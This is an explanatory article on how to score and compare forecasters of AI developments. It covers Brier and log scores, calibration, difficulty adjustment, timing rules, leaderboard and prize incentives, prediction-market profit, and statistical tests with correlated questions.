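# Identifying reliable forecasters on AI questions

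## What a forecasting track record is

A forecasting track record is the scored history of a person's predictions about events whose outcomes are now known. Officials, companies and funders have to act on predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) long before anyone can check them, and a track record is one of the few grounds they have for trusting one forecaster over another. The practice owes much to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who noticed in the 1980s that eminent analysts of the Cold War disagreed fundamentally about how it was going. He began collecting checkable predictions from experts to see which came true. Harford recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) that, by the time of Tetlock's 2005 book, the experts had proved barely more accurate than chance. A second book, in 2015, described a small group of people who were skilled at forecasting.

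### Questions and how they resolve

A track record consists of a forecaster's answers to forecasting questions. A forecasting question is a question about the future with written rules for how and when it will be resolved. The platform resolves a question by declaring an outcome, and can then score the forecasts. A probability forecast is the probability, from 0% to 100%, that a forecaster gives to an outcome.

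The forecasting platform Metaculus hosted the question *Will a large language model (LLM) solve ≥ 40% of FrontierMath questions* (2025), with a deadline of 11:59 pm Eastern time on 15 May 2025. LLMs are the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and FrontierMath is a benchmark (a standard set of test problems for AI systems) of very hard, original mathematics. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours. Fourteen people answered the question on 15 March, and together they gave Yes an 18% chance. Metaculus resolved it No on 16 May. By the end of the year the best score was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, but the No still stands because the question required a score of at least 40% by the deadline.

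Only administrators can resolve a question at Metaculus, and the platform likens the written criteria to a legal contract. Two careful people can reasonably read the same criteria differently, and one of them will then probably get a poor score through no fault of their own. Administrators resolve a question as Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened. They annul it when the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question has failed. Neither outcome counts towards anyone's score. Good Judgment Open, a rival site, lets first-released data stand even if the publisher later revises them, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, but its staff will step in if there is an obvious error. They once did so when a United Nations food agency overstated a figure for Pakistan a thousandfold.

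These rules are harder to apply to AI benchmarks because the benchmark itself can change. In June 2026 Epoch AI, the research group that runs FrontierMath, released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. It dropped twelve problems, seven of them from the hardest tier. Metaculus was then running *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, with a deadline of September 2026. It resolved the parts on three other benchmarks to a score but annulled the part on FrontierMath's hardest tier, probably because of the revision. Question writers can guard against some of this. For example, one FrontierMath question from the prediction market Manifold, which Mantic reproduces, counts only the original benchmark, even if Epoch AI later adds tiers or problems.

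### Scoring a probability

In 1950 Brier proposed a scoring rule for weather forecasts, which is where Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, begin the history of such rules. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over questions:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here n is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to Yes on question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the answer was Yes and 0 if it was No. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens.

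The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Log score = ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

A higher log score is better, and the best possible score is 0. The same 70% forecast scores ln 0.7 = −0.36 if the event happens and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if it does not. On the FrontierMath question, the group's 18% forecast has a Brier score of 0.03 and a log score of −0.20, which are both respectable.

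| Forecast for Yes | Brier if Yes | Brier if No | Log if Yes | Log if No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | −0.01 | −4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | −0.001 | −6.91 |

The two rules diverge at the bottom of the table. If a forecaster moves from 99% to 99.9% and is wrong, the Brier score barely worsens, because it cannot exceed 1, but the log score penalty grows by half. A forecaster who gave the true outcome no chance would get a log score of minus infinity. Metaculus only accepts yes/no forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%, according to its *Scores FAQ*. The choice of rule therefore matters a good deal for anyone who was very sure that AI would not do something it later did.

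Published Brier scores also come in more than one version. Good Judgment Open adds the squared gaps for Yes and No, so a correct 70% forecast scores 0.18 instead of 0.09, and the worst possible score is 2. Readers should check the version before comparing that site's scores with scores from elsewhere.

Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters can expect their best score by stating what they really believe. Not every plausible rule has this property. Suppose a platform simply paid out the probability given to the actual outcome. In Metaculus' example, someone who rightly thinks a die has a 17% chance of landing on six would average 0.72 by saying so and 0.80 by claiming 5%. Under the log score honesty wins, with −0.45 against −0.54. For the Brier score a line of algebra is enough. If the forecaster believes q and states p, the expected score is

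q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is zero only when p equals q, and the second does not depend on the forecast. A forecaster who correctly assigns 70% to each of many events will still average 0.21, so a raw Brier score depends on both the forecaster's skill and how predictable the questions were.

### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Good calibration alone is little evidence that a forecaster is reliable.

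Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, imagine a place where it rains on every odd day and never on even days. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on odd days and 0% on even days, while another gives 50% every day. Both are calibrated, since it rains on half of the days when the second forecaster says 50%, but only the first helps someone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25, respectively.

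The Brier score separates them because it is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score. Both use bins, each containing all the days with the same forecast. The calibration score is the average squared distance between each bin's forecast and the frequency of rain in that bin. The refinement score is the average variance of the weather within bins, which is low when the days in each bin had similar weather. A third forecaster who says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days has a calibration score of 1/16 and a refinement score of 0, for a total of about 0.06. That person is miscalibrated but still far more useful than the one who always says 50%. Anyone who has seen the record can correct for the miscalibration by reading "75%" as "it will rain", but can't do the same with a constant 50%, which doesn't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

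A forecaster can also be calibrated without knowing the subject. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a mechanical procedure can produce calibrated forecasts whatever the weather does, with no knowledge of meteorology. Foster and Hart conclude that a test of expertise should use the Brier score rather than calibration, though calibration is worth having. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) gives a practical reason for the same preference: predictions more specific than the average rate of rain let people fit their decisions to their own needs. On AI questions, someone who learns that 30% of benchmark questions resolve Yes can be calibrated by answering 30% to all of them.

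### Who keeps records, and whose records they are

Metaculus asks its users for probabilities directly. It combines their answers into a community prediction, usually a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Good Judgment is a company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, the research team that won a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, from 2011 to 2015. It sells forecasts and runs the public site Good Judgment Open, which has more than 100,000 users according to the company's *Who are the Superforecasters?* The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is president, studies forecasting and runs tournaments and expert surveys. On prediction markets such as Polymarket and Manifold, people trade shares in an outcome for real or play money, and a trader's record is their profit or loss. Others read the share price as a probability.

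Three kinds of people come up often in this field. A superforecaster is someone selected for top accuracy in the Good Judgment Project's tournaments or on Good Judgment Open. A Pro Forecaster is someone Metaculus selects and pays based on their forecasting record on its platform. Metaculus draws on more than 11,000 resolved questions to find them. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RFI Pro Forecaster Program* also uses the title for its own paid group. A domain expert is someone chosen for their knowledge of the subject, regardless of their forecasting record.

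The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys domain experts and superforecasters for their forecasts about AI. Its more than 330 experts include computer scientists, people from the AI industry, economists and policy specialists. Its 60 superforecasters qualified through geopolitical tournaments, as the institute explains in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

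Superforecasters are more accurate than other people but far from perfect. On ForecastBench, an accuracy index that the institute runs, a forecaster who says 50% to everything scores 50 and a perfect one scores 100. Harford reports that the typical superforecaster scores 68.9 and an ordinary person 62.8. He points out that someone could also score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to each event on a list and having them all happen.

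### How soon AI questions can be checked

Questions about benchmark scores and company revenue resolve within months. 421 people answered a survey of such questions for 2025, which Epoch AI later helped to analyse. Their median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of the year was 40%, and the outcome was 40.7%. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Even on this timescale, one question, about OpenAI's own rating of how dangerously persuasive its models were, could not be resolved because OpenAI dropped the category in April.

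Questions about capability milestones can take years to resolve. For example, LEAP's panellists have forecast when AI would help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems with a million-dollar prize. A question about whether something will happen before 2030 can resolve Yes on any day before then, but it can resolve No only at the deadline. A track record checked before the deadline may therefore include correct forecasts that an event would happen, but no correct forecasts that it wouldn't.

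In a survey with 421 respondents, half expected "high-level machine intelligence" by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040. Epoch AI defines the term as unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, apparently including physical work. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* discusses the same survey but gives a definition that covers only cognitive tasks. A world with superb software and clumsy robots would meet only the second definition. Misha Yagudin, a forecaster quoted in Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, knows of at least five ways to turn "human-level" AI into a question that can be resolved.

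Forecasts of catastrophe may never resolve usefully. A question on whether AI will permanently disempower humanity would resolve Yes too late for anyone to learn from the result or collect a prize. A No can also be misleading. Sempere observes that a high forecast may prompt people to reduce the risk, and the forecaster who gave a sound warning then scores worse than one who saw no danger.

People build track records on questions that resolve in months and want to use them for questions about human-level AI and catastrophe. The tournament that produced the first superforecasters consisted of hundreds of geopolitical questions with horizons of months to a year. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* ranks past performance in the same broad domain first among the factors associated with accuracy in that tournament. Long-run AI questions differ from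 the tournament's in both subject and timescale. Sempere suspects that the difference in timescale could do active harm, because forecasters who get quick feedback may learn to expect slower change than other people do, which is a good habit over six months but could be a bad one over twenty years.

Short-run questions about AI test forecasters on the right subject, but over a shorter period than long-range forecasts cover. In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and those who expected it later scored about equally well, so a year of results did little to show which group was right. One possible explanation, from Epoch AI, is that two people can agree about where benchmark scores are heading but disagree about what the scores mean, because one of them thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to whether machines can do real work. The AI Futures Project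 notes that the respondents' accuracy on benchmarks would put human-level AI on course for 2030, but calls that inference naive.

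## Scoring forecasters who answered different questions

Forecasting platforms usually let people choose their questions, so two forecasters with long records may have answered few of the same ones. Their average Brier scores, where lower is better, can then rank them in the wrong order. Suppose Ana answers easy questions and averages 0.02, while the crowd averages 0.01 on the same questions. Ben answers hard ones and averages 0.20, where the crowd averages 0.24. Ana's score is a tenth of Ben's, but Ben is the better forecaster, since someone who already had the crowd's forecasts would become more accurate by using his instead and less accurate by using hers.

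AI questions can differ greatly in difficulty. Anyone who gives a 1% chance that a large AI company will close next month will almost certainly get a Brier score of 0.0001, where lower is better. Whether the best score on a benchmark will pass the level its trend points to is close to a coin toss, and even an excellent forecaster may average only a little below 0.25 on such questions. People can therefore improve their raw scores just by choosing easier questions, as Zong, Ritter and Hovy point out in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020).

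*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) at first avoided the problem by giving everyone the same questions. AI systems had to answer every question in a set of 1,000. If a system missed one, the organisers filled the gap with 50%, or with the crowd's forecast if the question came from a prediction market or forecasting site. This works for a single round, but a model released in 2025 can't go back and forecast the events of 2024, and few people have time for 1,000 questions.

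### Adjusting for difficulty

One remedy is to compare each forecast with other people's forecasts on the same question. Zong and colleagues ranked users of Good Judgment Open on 441 yes/no questions by standardising their scores. They took each person's Brier score on a question, subtracted the mean score for that question and divided by the standard deviation, a measure of the scores' spread. If the mean is 0.24 and the standard deviation is 0.08, a score of 0.20 becomes −0.5, or half a standard deviation better than average.

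Dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the penalty for missing an unlikely event. Suppose three people give an event 1%, 3% and 5%. If it doesn't happen, the standard deviation of their Brier scores is 0.001. If it does, the standard deviation is 0.03, about 32 times as large. Relative to a false alarm, a missed event therefore counts about 1/32 as much as it would under the ordinary Brier score. A newcomer who believed 3% and knew the formula would do best to say about 0.1%. Zong and colleagues applied the formula after the fact, so it can't have influenced the forecasts in their data, but a platform that announced it in advance would reward people for giving rare events lower probabilities than they believed.

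Subtracting without dividing avoids this. Good Judgment Open's main measure, the Relative Brier Score, compares each user with the crowd. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) uses the median of the previous 11 forecasts from different people as the crowd, so someone who answers in the first week is compared with what others thought that week.

ForecastBench now subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty and adds back the average difficulty, a formula that *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) sets out:

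Adjusted Brier score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

If the crowd's score stands for difficulty, and Ana's and Ben's questions make up the whole pool in equal numbers, the average difficulty is 0.125. The adjustment reverses their order:

| | Raw Brier | Difficulty | Adjusted Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.135 |
| Ben | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.085 |

For questions that come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, ForecastBench's main leaderboard uses the Brier score of the market's own price as the difficulty. No such price exists for questions that its software generates from statistical series, such as inflation rates. There the organisers fit a model in which each score is the sum of a forecaster effect and a question effect. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe the method in *How well can large language models predict the future?*

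Suppose Ana scores 0.10 on question 1 and 0.20 on question 2, while Ben scores 0.15 on question 2 and 0.25 on question 3. Ana has the better raw average, 0.15 against 0.20. But Ben beat her by 0.05 on the only question they share, so a model that adjusts for difficulty takes 0.05 as the difference in skill and attributes the rest to difficulty. It estimates that question 3 is 0.10 harder than question 2 and that question 1 is 0.10 easier. *An IRT forecasting model* does something similar with item response theory, a family of methods from educational testing that estimates people's ability and the difficulty of test items together.

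The weakness of this method is that it depends on overlap between the questions forecasters answered. GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from February 2025, shared no questions with the superforecasters, who answered theirs in July 2024. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the two are compared only indirectly, through other models. Good Judgment makes the same criticism in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. The criticism is sound, though the company has an interest in the result because it sells human forecasts.

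The adjustment still seems much better than using raw Brier scores. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench, reports simulations by the Forecasting Research Institute in which the true ranking of forecasters was known. The difficulty-adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, against 0.64 for raw Brier scores. In the live data, Dominus found that the adjustment slightly favours people who get hard questions. When the market's Brier score is 0.10 worse on one question than on another, the average forecaster's is only about 0.07 worse, so subtracting the full 0.10 overcorrects. Fixing this barely changed the superforecasters' score, which went from −0.0173 to −0.0179 before adding the average difficulty.

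The average difficulty causes a separate problem, because it changes as more questions resolve. ForecastBench's 0-to-100 scale is the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √adjusted Brier score)

An adjusted Brier score of 0.09 becomes an index of 70. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell by 4.7 points, although their forecasts and their score relative to the market had not changed. The index fell because the question pool had become harder, which raised the constant that the formula adds to everyone's score. Readers can therefore use the index to compare two forecasters on the same day, but not to track one forecaster over several months.

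The index is also not a proper scoring rule. Its creators at the Forecasting Research Institute first said it was, but later accepted a reader's correction. On a single question, the index equals 100 times the probability given to the actual outcome, which is the improper rule from the die example. This doesn't affect the ranking, because a lower average Brier score always gives a higher index.

### Baseline, peer and head-to-head scores

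Metaculus builds its scores on the log score. Its baseline score compares a forecaster with someone who gives every outcome the same chance. For a yes/no question, where p is the probability given to the actual outcome, it works out as

Baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

A 50% forecast earns a baseline score of 0, a 70% forecast earns 49 if the event happens, and a perfect forecast earns 100. The score doesn't adjust for difficulty, so everybody scores high on easy questions.

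The peer score compares a forecaster with the others who answered the same question. It is the forecaster's log score minus the others' average log score, with the difference multiplied by 100. Suppose an event happens after one person gave it 70% and three others gave it 50%, 60% and 40%. The first person's log score is −0.357. The others average (−0.693 − 0.511 − 0.916) / 3 = −0.707. The difference is 0.350, so the first person's peer score is 35.

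| Forecast | Log score | Peer score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.357 | +35.0 |
| 60% | −0.511 | +14.5 |
| 50% | −0.693 | −9.9 |
| 40% | −0.916 | −39.6 |

The peer scores on a question always add up to zero. If the event had not happened, the 70% forecast would have scored about −50.

Metaculus used to compare forecasters with the community prediction, which is so hard to beat that most of them had negative scores, and many found this demoralising. Metaculus credits Sempere with suggesting the peer score instead. A positive peer score is easier to get because it only requires doing better than the average participant, which the community prediction usually does too. The score also depends on who else is forecasting, so 10 points are harder to earn against Pro Forecasters than against beginners.

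The most direct way to compare two forecasters is to keep only the questions both answered and score the pair as if nobody else had taken part. Metaculus calls the result a head-to-head score. This method needs no estimate of question difficulty, but it discards every question that only one of them answered, which can change the result a great deal. Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking and Beyond* gives interim results from September 2024 for a tournament of AI forecasting bots. One bot ranked 40th among the bots but 1st in head-to-head scores against the Pro Forecasters' median. Part of the reason was a question about whether the song "Rockstar" would win a music award. The bot gave it 1%, the song won, and the bot's peer score was −383. The Pro Forecasters had not answered that question, so it was excluded from the head-to-head comparison. Metaculus attributes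 swings of this kind to chance.

Metaculus now ranks AI models by combining head-to-head results into a single skill score. It counts only forecasts from a model's first year because performance tends to fall as the training data ages.

### When the forecast was made

Forecasting usually gets easier as the deadline approaches. On the 2025 FrontierMath question, someone who first answered the day before the deadline needed to do little more than look up the best score so far. The Good Judgment Project's standard Brier score averaged a person's errors over the days when they had an active forecast, with no penalty for the days before they started. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Individual foresight* that this lets people improve their scores by waiting.

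They compare several ways to handle missing days. One fills them with the average score of everyone who did forecast, but the group also improves over time, so latecomers still benefit. Another treats each missing day as a 50% forecast. They prefer a version of this that also weights each day by its number, so that day 10 counts ten times as much as day 1. For example, on a ten-day question that resolves Yes, Ana waits until day 9 and then says 90%, while Ben says 60% for eight days and then 90%.

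| Scoring method | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Average over days with a forecast | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Missing days count as 50% | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Missing days count as 50%, later days weigh more | 0.17 | 0.11 |

Schuler and colleagues defend giving late errors more weight, even though early forecasts are the ones that leave time to act. They argue that a person who is right early and wrong later, when the question is easier, was probably lucky at the start.

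The researchers tested the scores on 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions from the Good Judgment Project's tournament. The scores that allow for timing agreed almost perfectly with one another (associations of 0.94 to 1.00) but much less with the ordinary Brier score (0.63 to 0.69). In practice, then, it matters a lot whether a platform penalizes missing days and very little how it weights the rest. The evidence that timing-based scores measure skill better is weaker. It comes partly from a simulation in which skilled forecasters tended to start earlier, and the time-weighted scores lost their advantage when the researchers removed that link.

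Metaculus gives a forecaster a score of 0 for any time before their first forecast, then averages their scores over the whole life of the question. If a question is open for five days and the answer is Yes, someone who skips the first day, says 40% on the second, 70% on the next two and 80% on the last gets daily baseline scores of 0, −32, 49, 49 and 68, which average 27. Metaculus also records coverage, the share of a question's life during which a person had a forecast standing.

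Questions such as "Will this happen before 2030?" need another rule because only a Yes can end them early. If scoring stopped at resolution, people could game the scoring by forecasting nearly 100% at the start and lowering their forecasts later. Metaculus therefore gives everyone 0 for the time between an early resolution and the planned closing date, and includes those zeros in the average.

Interim leaderboards can also mislead when questions can resolve Yes early but No only at the deadline. Metaculus gives the example of 100 such questions that run for ten years, each with a 20% chance of Yes. After one year, about two have resolved, both Yes. A forecaster who said 50% on every question has an average log score of −0.69, while one who correctly said 20% has −1.61. After ten years, the averages are −0.69 and −0.50, so the second forecaster is ahead. Many AI questions have this form, so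 an interim leaderboard can make people who expect fast progress look better than they are. Leaving early resolutions out of the scores until the scheduled date fixes this.

Time-averaging also rewards people for constantly updating. Someone with excellent judgment who forgets a question for two months will score badly. Spot scores avoid this by counting only the forecast that stands at one chosen moment, and Metaculus used them for its bot tournament. Published records can also differ in when they score forecasts. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* distinguishes a Brier score at resolution from one averaged over the time a question was open, which is the score a visitor would find, on average, on a random day.

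### Numeric forecasts

Many AI questions ask for a number, such as a company's revenue or a benchmark score, and forecasters answer with a probability distribution. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to these questions. It takes every possible threshold, asks what probability the forecaster gave to a result at or below it, and adds up the squared errors:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx

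F(x) is the forecast probability that the result is at most x, y is the actual result, and the bracket is 1 if y is at most x and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. Suppose revenue turns out to be $30 billion. A forecaster who was certain of $16 billion scores 14, the size of the miss. One who spread the probability evenly between $14 billion and $18 billion scores 13.3. One who spread it evenly between $10 billion and $40 billion scores 3.3.

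Metaculus uses a log score instead, based on the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the actual result. This is simpler, but gives no credit for being close. Two people with narrow curves, one around $5 billion and the other around $28 billion, could get the same poor score, though the second was nearly right. Metaculus surveyed its users about the two approaches, found opinion fairly split, and kept the log score.

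The CRPS is expressed in the question's units, so averaging scores in dollars with scores in percentage points gives a meaningless number. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) uses a related measure of error, the weighted interval score, and takes the logarithm of each forecaster's score divided by the typical score on that question. A forecaster with half the typical error gets −0.69, whether the question was about revenue or exam results.

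Even with a suitable score, differences in timing can distort a comparison between topics. Metaculus community predictions on numeric AI questions had an average log score of 0.70 when the questions closed, compared with 2.17 for all numeric questions. But many of the AI questions had closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on the site, so Muehlbacher considers the comparison a bit unfair.

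### Leaderboards and prizes

A leaderboard can add or average a forecaster's scores across questions. Adding favors people who answer more questions. Metaculus awards its baseline medals by total score, so someone who does slightly better than chance on 1,000 questions can beat someone who does extremely well on 50.

Ranking forecasters by their average score rewards them for being selective. When Metaculus first ranked people by average peer score, the winners had all answered fewer than five questions and been extremely lucky. It then required at least 30 questions, and the winners had all answered between 30 and 40. Metaculus addressed this by adding imaginary questions, each scored 0, to bring every shorter record up to 40. The current version, described in Metaculus' *Medals FAQ*, divides a person's total peer score by their total coverage, and treats any coverage below 30 as 30. Someone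 who averages +60 on five questions therefore scores 300/30 = 10, less than someone who averages +15 over 60 questions.

An average score can still discourage people from answering. A forecaster who averages +20 will lower that average by answering a question where they expect +10, even though their forecast would be better than most. Metaculus tournaments rank people by the sum of their peer scores, counting skipped questions as 0, so the same forecaster would gain by answering.

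Prizes create a different problem because they can reward exaggeration. Proper scoring rules encourage honest forecasts from people who want the best expected score, but someone competing for first place wants the best chance of beating everyone else. Suppose 100 people forecast ten unrelated events, each with a 70% chance of happening. Ninety-nine of them say 70% every time, and one says 90%. The exaggerator has a worse expected Brier score, 0.25 against 0.21, but has a 15% chance of winning outright, which happens if nine or ten of the events occur. If that person had also said 70%, all 100 would have tied, and a random tie-break would have given each a 1% chance of winning. A CV that lists only someone's best finishes encourages the same exaggeration.

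Metaculus weakens the incentive to gamble by dividing the prize money in proportion to the square of each person's total peer score. A total of 200 still earns four times as much as 100, so some reward for gambling remains. Metaculus considers the method essentially proper for tournaments with enough independent questions, but says that tournaments on a single topic, such as AI progress, have highly correlated questions by design. Schuler and colleagues point to contest designs by Witkowski and others in which forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. In one of these, each question awards a point by lottery, a better score gives a forecaster a better chance of winning it, and the person with the most points wins the contest.

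Forecasters can also get decent scores without any judgment of their own by repeating the community prediction, which beats most individuals. Metaculus hides this prediction for the first few days of many questions, so forecasts from that period are better evidence of a person's own skill.

### Trading profit as a record

On a prediction market, a Yes share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a trader who buys at 50 cents and correctly puts the probability at 60% can expect to make 10 cents a share. Profit therefore accounts for how hard a question is, because a trader who only agrees with the price earns nothing on average. This is a demanding standard, since Dominus found that most entries on ForecastBench did worse than the market price they had been shown.

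For a trader who follows the Kelly rule, profit is a head-to-head log score against the market price. The rule sets the stake that makes a trader's money grow fastest in the long run. If the trader believes Yes is 60% likely and the price is 50 cents, the rule is to stake 20% of their money. A Yes then multiplies their money by 1.2 and a No by 0.8. Each multiplier is the trader's probability for that outcome divided by the market's (60/50 and 40/50), so the logarithm of the trader's wealth changes by their log score minus the market's.

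Few people trade this way, and their profits also depend on things other than how accurately they forecast events. Two traders may both buy at 50 cents because they think an event is 60% likely, but one stakes $100 and the other $10,000. If the event happens, the second makes a hundred times as much money from the same forecast. Someone who buys at 20 cents and sells at 35 cents after a rumour has made 75%, even if the event never happens. That trader forecast how other traders would react, which is a different skill. Others profit by reading the news a few minutes before the price moves, or by noticing that the small print of a question will produce a surprising resolution. Fees and thin trading can also keep a good forecaster's profits low, since a trader may know that a price is wrong but be unable to buy enough shares to profit from it.

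Trades also leave out most of what a forecaster thinks. A purchase at 30 cents shows that the buyer probably thought the chance was above 30%, but not whether they thought it was 35% or 90%, and a decision not to trade leaves no record. Metaculus notes that markets do have one advantage over time-averaged scores, since traders needn't keep updating their forecasts. A full list of trades, with dates, prices and stakes, is much better evidence than a total profit. With it, an outsider can recalculate the results as if every trade had the same stake, separate the shares held to resolution from those sold early, and check whether the events happened more often than the purchase prices implied.

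## Telling skill from luck when AI questions are few and related

One forecaster can outscore another over a set of 40 questions without being any better. To check whether a lead reflects skill, an evaluator can compare the two forecasters' scores on each question and estimate how large an average gap chance alone could produce. The usual version of this check makes people too confident on AI questions because many of the outcomes share an underlying cause.

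### Testing a lead

Take every question both people answered and subtract one Brier score from the other. The average of these paired differences is the lead. Its standard error, the typical amount by which chance moves it, is the standard deviation of the differences (s) divided by the square root of the number of questions (n):

Standard error = s / √n

The lead plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is a 95% confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, the lead is significant at the 5% level, meaning two equally good forecasters would end up that far apart less than 5% of the time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of AI tests, recommends pairing because contestants tend to find the same questions hard, and subtracting their scores removes that shared difficulty. Karger and colleagues give the extreme case of one model beating another by the same tiny amount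 on every question. The paired differences then establish the lead with certainty, however much each model's scores vary.

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that in early 2026 a team of ten Pro Forecasters beat a team of ten AI bots by an average of 1.25 head-to-head points on 99 questions, with a 95% interval from −2.37 to 4.87. That implies a standard deviation of about 18 points per question and a standard error of about 1.8, so the lead was smaller than one standard error. Metaculus warns against calling this a tie, since the data are also compatible with a modest lead for either side. In the second quarter of 2025, the Pro Forecasters had led by 20 points, and Metaculus put the interval at 11 to 29. The gap was so large that 93 questions were enough to detect it.

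The number of questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage d at the 5% level is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

The 1.96 is the threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 is the extra margin needed for the measured lead to pass that threshold 80% of the time. For a true Brier advantage of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.15 per question, n is about 440. Halving the advantage quadruples n to nearly 1,800.

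| Independent questions | Chance the better forecaster is ahead | Chance the lead is significant |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 13% |
| 100 | 91% | 27% |
| 200 | 97% | 47% |
| 440 | 99.7% | 80% |

These inputs are realistic. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) shows that the standard deviation is at most about the typical gap between the two people's probabilities, so 0.15 suits a pair who usually disagree by 15 percentage points or slightly more. An advantage of 0.02 is bigger than it looks, because the Brier score penalizes small errors very lightly. Someone whose probabilities are always ten points off scores only 0.01 per question worse than a perfect forecaster. MacKay calculates that, if the questions are coin tosses, that person still has a 16% chance of beating the perfect forecaster over 100 questions and a 2% chance over 400.

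Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* reaches a similar result by simulation, comparing a perfect forecaster with others whose forecasts contain random noise. With 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a paired test found a significant lead less than half the time. One reader objected that a difference too small to detect with 100 questions may not matter. The author replied that being consistently off by ten points does matter, and that even that gap is hard to detect.

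### Why AI questions count for less

All of these calculations assume that the questions are independent, but AI questions mostly aren't, because benchmark scores, company revenue and capability milestones all depend on the pace of AI progress. If a new training method makes models much better at mathematics and coding, a dozen benchmark questions may resolve Yes together, and revenue may rise too. A forecaster who expected that one development then gets credit on each of those questions.

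The effective number of questions is how many independent questions would carry as much information as a set of related ones. If every pair of questions has the same correlation ρ, it is

Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The denominator, known as the design effect, is the factor by which correlation inflates the variance of an average. With 40 questions and a correlation of 0.2, it is 8.8, so the 40 questions count as about 4.5 independent ones. As n grows, the effective number of questions approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation it stays below 5 however many questions are added.

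| Questions asked | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 13.6 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 20 | 5 | 2 |

With a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error on 40 such questions is 0.07, compared with 0.024 from the ordinary formula. Adding more questions could not bring it below 0.067, which is more than three times the 0.02 advantage.

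The relevant correlation is between the paired score differences, not between the outcomes. A year of fast AI progress helps two equally bullish forecasters alike, so the gain cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. It doesn't cancel if one forecaster is bullish and the other bearish. Nobody can measure this correlation from a single period, because shared luck shifts all the differences together without changing their spread. The 0.2 is therefore only an illustration.

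Tests of AI models show that the correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* found that accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error, which is equivalent to losing about nine-tenths of the questions. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) ran each of its code-editing tasks 13 times and found design effects from 2.4 to 12.4, so at the top of that range 13 runs gave about as much information as one.

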